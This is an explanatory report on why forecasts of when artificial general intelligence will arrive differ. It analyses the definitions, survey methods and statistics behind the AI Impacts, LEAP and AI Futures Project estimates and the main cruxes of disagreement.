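# Disagreement over AGI Timelines: What Probability Estimates Show, Whom They Leave Out and How to Weigh Them

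## The forecasts and the dispute about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers, executives and experienced forecasters publish estimates of when someone will succeed. Their estimates range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. People disagree about the dates and about whether anyone should assign dates or probabilities to AGI at all.

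### The terms

"Matches or exceeds people" doesn't specify whether the machine has to match an average person or the best specialist, whether physical work counts, or whether a machine qualifies if it can do the job but costs a hundred times the wage. Forecasters settle these points differently. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as Hastings-Woodhouse quotes it in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (2025).

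Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the term describes an effect, while AGI describes an ability, machines well short of AGI could conceivably be transformative, and an AGI that cost too much to run might change little. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In spring 2026 its organisers asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35% probability to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's, and 11% to one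 like the rise of humans.

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. People often summarize it as a single year, but different ways of choosing that year can give different answers. For example, if someone gives 10% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 8% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, the most likely single year is 2028. The median, which most surveys report, is 2031, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

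The distinction between the most likely year and the median caused some trouble for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), whose *AI 2027* describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

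A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, which is separate from their AGI timeline. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and put p(doom) at 1%, or expect it in 2080 and put p(doom) at 50%. The research group AI Impacts asks about both in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method reports that in the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% on three versions of the extinction question and 10% on a fourth. One version covered only the next hundred years, so even p(doom) figures from the same survey can measure different things.

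### What 30% means for something that happens once

A 30% forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035 is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It can't be a measured frequency, because the event can't be repeated. One way to define a credence is by the bets a person would consider fair. Someone whose credence is 30% would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035, so they should buy at 20 cents and sell at 40. To be consistent, they must also put 70% on AGI not arriving by 2035 and at least 30% on its arriving by 2040.

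Checking such a credence takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if about three in ten of the events they call 30% likely do happen. But AGI can arrive at most once. If it came in 2029, that would not show that a 30% forecast had been wrong, though it would favour someone who had said 60% over someone who had said 5% by a factor of twelve. Forecasters can build up a record on elections, oil prices and next year's test scores, but people disagree about how far skill at forecasting those carries over to AGI.

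### The spread in late 2026

Company leaders have given some of the nearest dates. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, thought AGI was at most three years away. Shane Legg, another of its founders, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent in a December 2025 interview (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

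The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, revised its figures in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

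*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* contains the latest published ESPAI results for AI researchers at large. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published it in October 2025, but the 2,778 researchers surveyed gave their answers in October 2023. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) means that machines could do the same for every occupation.

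| Who | What they forecast | Date or probability | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, in Kanchwala | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | October 2026 |
| Shane Legg, in The Decoder | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 | December 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much | November 2026 |
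| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| LEAP experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute survey | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
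| LEAP superforecasters, same survey | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |

The LEAP dates carry a condition that is easy to lose. The year 2050 is the midpoint only of those futures in which the panel agrees, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%. So the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and their even-odds date falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

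Legg's forecast is for an easier target than Hassabis's, which makes it less bold than it looks. In Legg's scheme, "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories. According to The Decoder, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or about 2030 to 2033 if minimal AGI comes at the end of 2027. Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI, and Hassabis expects it around 2028 or 2029. Hassabis therefore has the shorter timeline for roughly the same target, though Legg's forecast is ten months older.

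The ESPAI rows need the most care. They are three years old, and AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024 whose results were still "coming soon" when it published its *FAQ*. The rows also show an odd gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound nearly the same. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That is a mistake, because the questionnaire told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap.

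### Who makes the forecasts

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it is unclear what qualifies a person to forecast AGI. Experience building advanced models could help, and so could a good forecasting record, but few people have both.

Company leaders know how unreleased models perform, what the next training run will cost and how much of the research their own systems already do, none of which outsiders can look up. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and they think the laboratories are best placed to track it. But company leaders also use their forecasts to raise money and recruit staff, which gives outsiders a reason to discount those forecasts, though it is hard for outsiders to judge by how much.

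AI researchers know the technology and how past attempts to solve its problems succeeded or failed, but most aren't professional forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The LEAP "experts" are a broader group that includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry, so the expert estimates of 2050 and 2047 come from different kinds of expert as well as different questions.

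Superforecasters look for base rates, revise their estimates in small steps and track their accuracy, habits that a technical career does not necessarily teach. They mostly lack first-hand knowledge of how AI systems work, yet in the spring LEAP survey their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

Other forecasters build quantitative models, and the AI Futures Project is the best-known example here. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain one way to get from evidence to a date. Their milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They estimate the current "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the top companies, and subtract one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. They then estimate how long this quantity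 takes to double and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. For example, if the uplift is 1.5, the quantity is 0.5, and three doublings bring it to 4, which is an uplift of 5.

A forecaster who builds a model knows which assumption the date depends on, and can say what evidence would change it. Such evidence came in November, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before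 2029; now all of them expect one in 2027. Readers can see what changed the group's minds, which is more than most forecasters offer. But the model had just been badly wrong about a quantity at its centre, and the group could not say with confidence why.

Members of the public know what AI is doing in their own offices, schools and clinics, but not inside the laboratories. Their knowledge is more useful for predicting when AI will transform society than when a laboratory will first build AGI. They tend to expect slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked all three groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated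 it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred.

### Three disputes

AI Impacts defends asking for numerical forecasts because guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already acting on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. The answers also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Critics object that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions, so the public will be misled into taking a figure like "2047" for a measurement. AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' forecasts are rough estimates and probably not very reliable. Critics can add that the wording of a question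 moves the answer by years and that, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Defenders think a rough number is still more useful than a vague phrase, because other people can argue with it and later score it.

Another complaint is about who gets to take part. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the people who promote near-term predictions as insular and closed even to gentle criticism, more "a niche subculture" than a scientific community, in which members tell each other ever shorter timelines. People could be left out without any ill will. If a discussion requires a median and a probability, a historian of technology or a nurse who knows something relevant but has no number to offer may stay out of it. Sarma and colleagues, who are not hostile to forecasting, also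 find that it draws on a narrow set of disciplines, and they would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues publicly invited people to dispute their scenario and planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best alternatives, and the LEAP organisers put their questions to the public as well as to experts. The two sides disagree about whether an open invitation is enough when the forecasters choose the terms in which people must answer.

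Even people who accept the forecasts and the group that produced them disagree about how much weight to give them relative to qualitative judgement, which includes arguments about mechanisms, historical comparison, detailed scenarios and the impressions of people who use the systems every day. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios but not optimise around a single estimate. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They add that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, rest much of their argument on the date. They argue that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially,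 because companies are not on track to align such a system. A planner who expected the same system in 2050 could share all their worries about alignment and still reasonably choose to spend the next ten years on research.

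## Establishing what a forecast predicts

Two surveys give median dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) that are 17 years apart, but they define the term differently. The 2023 ESPAI has a median of 2047, and its definition covers every task, including physical work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* has a median of 2030 and defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. A system that could do all office work but couldn't fix a tap would meet the second definition but not the first. Some of the gap therefore comes from the definitions and some from disagreement about AI, and the dates alone don't show how much comes from each.

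Before comparing any two forecasts, a reader should find out:

- what has to happen;
- who or what will decide that it has happened;
- which statistic the headline figure is (a most likely year, a median, a probability by some date);
- what words the forecasters read, and what they read just before;
- who answered, and who was invited but didn't.

The two HLMI surveys asked about different events, and they also differ in how they combined forecasts and whom they recruited. AI Impacts averaged its respondents' whole probability distributions, while the AI Futures Project took the median of its forecasters' medians. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published papers at leading AI venues. The AI Futures Project ran a forecasting exercise for people interested enough to join, and it describes their timelines as "fairly aggressive".

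### What has to happen

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first full report on LEAP, covers AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. Distinguishing between these clears up many apparent disagreements. With driverless cars, for example, the capability is driving around a city without a human driver, which some cars could do years ago. Adoption is the share of journeys people take in them. They made 0.27% of American rideshare trips at the end of 2024, and LEAP's median expert expected that to reach 20% by the end of 2030. Impact is what happens to taxi drivers, road deaths and car ownership, which depends on capability, adoption and many other factors.

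LEAP also has separate forecasts for the use of AI at work and for white-collar employment. The median expert in 2025 thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4%. The median forecast was that white-collar employment would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Someone could accept both forecasts and also expect a laboratory to build AGI in 2029.

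The ESPAI questions concern a stage even before a system first exists. Besides HLMI, AI Impacts asked about 39 narrower tasks and told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has built a machine to do it. Full automation of labour (FAOL) likewise requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Human jobs could therefore last well beyond the FAOL date, although people sometimes read it as the year when those jobs run out. The machines might not exist yet in that year, and if they did, employers, regulators and customers could take decades to accept them, or refuse.

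### Who decides that it has happened

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that settle whether a forecast event has occurred. Platforms that score their users need them because, without them, two people who bet on "AGI by 2031" with different machines in mind could both claim to have won. Grace and colleagues note that the median on Metaculus, the best-known of these platforms, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Each date is a forecast of when the written conditions will be met. If those conditions are easier to meet than a reader's idea of AGI, the date will be too early for that reader, and if they include something peripheral that AI turns out to be bad at, it will be too late.

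Nobody has found a good set of conditions for something as broad as AGI. A test score is easy to check, but a machine can pass a test and still be useless at the job the test was meant to represent. A company's announcement is also easy to check, but companies have reasons to announce early. The LEAP organisers use test scores for some questions, such as when AI will succeed at eight-hour software tasks, but they count AGI as existing when more than half of the panel votes that it does. A vote handles odd cases better than any checklist could. However, panelists are then forecasting one another's opinions, and a panel that is slow to accept what a machine can do would push the date back even if the machine already existed.

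AI Impacts doesn't say who would decide whether HLMI has been reached, and its definition would make that hard to judge. Machines have to outperform human workers at *every* task, so a single exception is enough to delay the date. Anyone who answers the question literally is forecasting when machines will surpass humans at the last remaining task, but most respondents probably have something looser in mind.

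### How AI Impacts gets from 2,778 people to one year

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. These were all the researchers in that group whose contact details it could find. It paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML and drew 738 responses, but in 2023 researchers from the four added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

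AI Impacts randomly assigned each person only some of the questions. It asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI, which it defined as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered the question about FAOL, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

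AI Impacts then asked for dates in two ways. It asked half of the respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). A person with a settled probability distribution would describe the same curve either way, but the two groups' answers differed. Those who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who named probabilities.

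Changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, while a year of AI progress, including the launch of ChatGPT, moved the combined result by 13. Comparing a survey that used one framing with a later survey that used the other could therefore create a large false trend or hide a real one. AI Impacts avoids this by using both framings in every round and combining the answers. The shift from 2022 to 2023 also appears among fixed-probabilities respondents alone, so the wording probably didn't cause it.

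Grace and colleagues then turn each respondent's three answers into a complete forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, one of a family of lopsided curves with a long tail towards later dates. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly, but it can come close, and it gives a probability for all the years in between. Its cumulative probability always climbs to 100% in the end, so it can't represent the belief of a respondent who thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will *never* be feasible.

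The researchers then average the curves by taking, for each year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that HLMI has arrived. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The year 2047 is when the average of researchers' probability curves reaches 50%. People often describe it as what the typical AI researcher expects, but few individual forecasts may be close to the average. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2048 at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The mean is about 36%, but the middle researcher said 20%.

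In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers and found that the choice between mean and median had a large effect on the results, while the choice of curve to fit had hardly any. Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving them equal weight. After merging, the median expert thinks it 20% likely that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave anything from 1% to 60% for 2048. The figure "50% by 2047" comes from the same survey. Adamczewski had very high confidence that showing the range of answers was an improvement, only moderate confidence about merging the two questions, and very low confidence about preferring the median to the mean. The spread therefore seems the safest thing to quote. A bigger sample would not have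 shrunk it. The confidence band around the average narrowed between 2022 and 2023 only because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

The survey results could also be skewed by who chose not to respond. When Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts reasonably replied that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and that people who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. But that evidence mostly concerns p(doom), not timelines. AI Impacts does know that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond (84% of the overall rate) and expected HLMI sooner, so a more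 representative sample might give a slightly earlier date. It can't know how the other non-respondents would have answered.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and had announced the results by August 2026, under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The summary calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents of the year before. "Sooner than we thought" suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, so 2047 and 2116 are probably later than researchers expected even at the end of 2024. The summary gives no new median.

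### Why tasks and occupations come out 69 years apart

It is strange that respondents expect FAOL in 2116, so long after HLMI in 2047. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or shortly after it if combining tasks into a job is itself difficult. Yet respondents put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so different kinds of researcher answering each question can't explain the gap.

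Grace and colleagues suggest some possible explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before the HLMI question, respondents read an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group did not get this instruction, so some of them may have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban. The FAOL group also first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than people who are asked about "every task" without that preparation. Respondents may also not have seen the two milestones as closely connected.

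The warm-up seems a more convincing explanation than the missing instruction, which could explain the gap only if many people had imagined, without being asked, a disruption big enough to delay the median by 69 years. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by giving half of the FAOL group the missing instruction and some of the HLMI group the list of jobs.

The gap between the medians also exaggerates the difference in opinion. The two milestones reach 10% probability only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037. The average FAOL curve then takes another 79 years to rise from 10% to 50%, and on a curve that flat, a difference of a few percentage points can move the median by decades. Comparing the probabilities for a single year would be more informative than comparing medians.

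Another ESPAI question gives modest support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress forward gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. The support is only modest because reaching human level in one research area is easier than reaching it in all of them. Until someone explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, quoting only 2047 or only 2116 hides how much the date depends on the question asked.

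### LEAP's AGI question

For its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute picks prominent people and sends them new questions every month through 2028, whereas AI Impacts writes to everyone on a list of authors. At its launch in June 2025 the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the American population. Panelists also give written reasons, which totalled 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

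Many of the experts are not engineers, but the early results don't support attributing any late dates to the economists among them. The institute compared its four kinds of expert with each other on every question where one direction clearly meant more progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

Besides the 90th-percentile professionals and the limit on cost, the Forecasting Research Institute put some finer conditions into its spring 2026 definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available, and it must beat those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, with 2025 as the standard of human performance. (A footnote to the same announcement has a different bar, the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 90th percentile and the top are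 a long way apart in most professions.)

This target is easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and permits a machine that costs four times as much as a person, which the ESPAI definition rules out. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Their median was 2050, even though both differences would lead one to expect an earlier date than the ESPAI's.

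The LEAP date could be later partly because the system must be on sale and a majority of the panel must agree that it qualifies. The 90th percentile may also be a higher standard than "human workers", which doesn't specify how good the workers are. The LEAP figure is the median expert's forecast, while the ESPAI figure is the midpoint of an average curve. The LEAP forecast also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 fall to roughly 20% and 60%. The LEAP experts may be more sceptical than the ESPAI researchers were, but the difference between 2050 and 2047 can't establish that.

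### The 23% that was not a probability

The first LEAP wave, in summer 2025, included a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. No instrument can measure which description best matches reality, so the organisers again relied on the panel's judgement. They asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

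Those are forecast vote shares. Two panelists could both answer 23% while holding different beliefs. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate", and so gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, and reports the average, so gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning. Nobody can therefore infer the probability from the answer.

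The institute released its report on 10 November 2025 and presented the figures as probabilities, both there and in its online summaries. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Within five days a critic had published a post objecting to the question's design and to this way of presenting the figures. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that the report should have made clear that panelists were choosing the *best matching* scenario, and he promised a revision. That change alone would still have left the figure presented as a probability. The critic then raised the more serious objection that panelists had never given probabilities, and by 21 November titotal, who writes about forecasting under that pseudonym, apparently agreed. The institute changed the report and its summary to describe the share of panelists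 the average expert expected to choose each scenario. The critic credited titotal with an important part in getting this changed, and titotal later published a full explanation of the error.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the wrong version, "only a 23% chance", in a December blog post summarising the panel's findings. One forecaster who had taken the survey admitted to misreading the question in the same way, and took that as decent evidence that it was too confusing to be useful. If other panelists made the same mistake while answering, the 23% is an average of vote shares and probabilities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

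The critic originally objected that even the slow scenario described fairly capable AI, and that there was no slower option. A defender replied that experts had given the slow scenario a low probability, which suggested they didn't find it wildly ambitious as a minimum. The critic answered that the results can't show that the wording was sound, since a defender could have cited a high probability just as easily. The critic's argument is stronger. The descriptions were also open to loose readings. One panelist wrote that moderate progress was already achievable with proper use of existing technology.

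The answers still give some information about the experts' own views. The experts expected their colleagues to disagree in 2030 about how fast AI had moved, with a sizeable minority calling it rapid. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that rapid progress is practically impossible, but it doesn't give a numerical estimate of anyone's timeline. The 2026 AGI question also relies on a vote, but the institute asked for the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree, so a panelist can answer with a true credence.

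### One forecast, several years

Even a forecast with a precisely defined event and a fair judge can lead to different headlines, depending on which statistic someone reports. Here is an invented distribution for one person's AGI timeline.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030–34 | 20% | 62% |
| 2035–50 | 18% | 80% |
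| After 2050 | 10% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The 2030–34 row has a larger number, 20%, but it covers five years, at about 4% each. The median falls in 2030–34, at the end of 2031 if the 20% is spread evenly. So this person can truthfully say that AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year, that it will probably not arrive before 2031, and that there is an 82% chance it won't arrive in 2027.

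The forecast has no mean date, because calculating one requires multiplying each date by its probability, and "never" has no date. Dropping the "never" row gives a mean for the worlds where AGI does arrive, but that mean depends heavily on the vaguest part of the forecast. It is about 2037 if "after 2050" means 2075 on average, and about 2051 if it means 2200. The mode and the median are the same in both cases, which is a good reason for surveys to report medians. Dropping the "never" row shifts the median slightly, from 2031 to 2030. The LEAP median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving.

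The distribution also has to change as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. Rescaling the remaining 82% to 100% makes 2028 the most likely year and moves the median from 2031 to 2034. Leaving the median at 2031 would be a mistake because 2027 held 18% of the original probability, though onlookers may complain that the forecaster keeps pushing the date back.

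Anyone who took the year in the title of *AI 2027* for a median confused the median with the mode, a misunderstanding that its authors' later note was meant to prevent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions that Eli Lifland, a co-author, at one point had a median of around 2031 for AGI. The invented distribution has the same median and gives an 18% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, but a reader who made this mistake would think the forecaster gave at least a 50% chance.

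The mistake also affects how people would score the forecast. If 2027 ended without AGI, a reader who had taken the year in the title for a median would think the authors had missed badly. But a forecaster with the invented distribution would have expected that result, giving it a probability of 82%. It would be only slight evidence against them compared with a sceptic who gave it 98%.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project gave less than even odds to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In its November 2026 update, the group makes a bolder claim, that it expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", could easily give the mistaken impression that the group has returned to its original forecast. The new milestone also has its own definition, which a reader would need to check before comparing the two forecasts.

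## Finding out why experts disagree

Experts who agree on a definition and look at the same evidence can still make forecasts decades apart. Sarma and colleagues find this even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November 2026, is a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, but not on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

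A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's view on the main question. Three cruxes account for much of the argument over AGI: whether current methods are enough to reach it, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Whether current methods are enough

Companies build today's leading models by training large neural networks to predict text and then rewarding them for completing tasks. Some experts expect this method to produce AGI with more computing power and steady refinements. Others think that models built this way lack something important, such as the ability to learn a new job from a few weeks' experience, and that nobody can predict when someone will invent a way to provide it.

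The recipe has kept working for longer than many people expected. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. In January 2026, when the record on software tasks was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated a newer model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contains few very long tasks and the best models were near the limit of what it could measure.

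Progress has been much faster on work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to verify and the work needs few new ideas. It forecasts 90% reliability on tasks that take hours or days. Easy checking helps because developers can reward correct answers automatically during training, and the model can test its own work and try again during use.

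People on both sides can claim support from this. Anyone who expected the recipe to stall at short tasks was wrong, but most of the evidence against them comes from tasks with clear answers. The disagreement has narrowed to whether skill at checkable work carries over to work whose results take years to judge, such as running a company or choosing a research direction. According to the AI Futures Project, the model Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, in preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research. But this evidence also comes from tasks whose answers P-Zero could verify.

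### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Adoption can lag far behind capability because firms have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve some uses, and physical jobs need robots as well as software.

Revenue is a rough measure of how much people use AI. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would have sped up even if neither company grew any faster. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

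Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have slowed. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times its level a year earlier but only about 47% above the previous quarter, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by 4.7, which is still very fast for a company of its size, but this doesn't settle the crux for either side. Revenue also understates the value of AI where competition from free models keeps prices down, and it doesn't distinguish a firm that has automated a department from one that has bought a subscription for everybody in it.

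This crux matters a lot for forecasts of full automation or transformative AI. It matters much less for the AI Futures Project's dates, because a company that builds an automated researcher can immediately use it internally. Outside customers affect those dates mainly by paying for the computing power.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

The strongest new evidence of 2026 bears on the third crux. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team found that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward.

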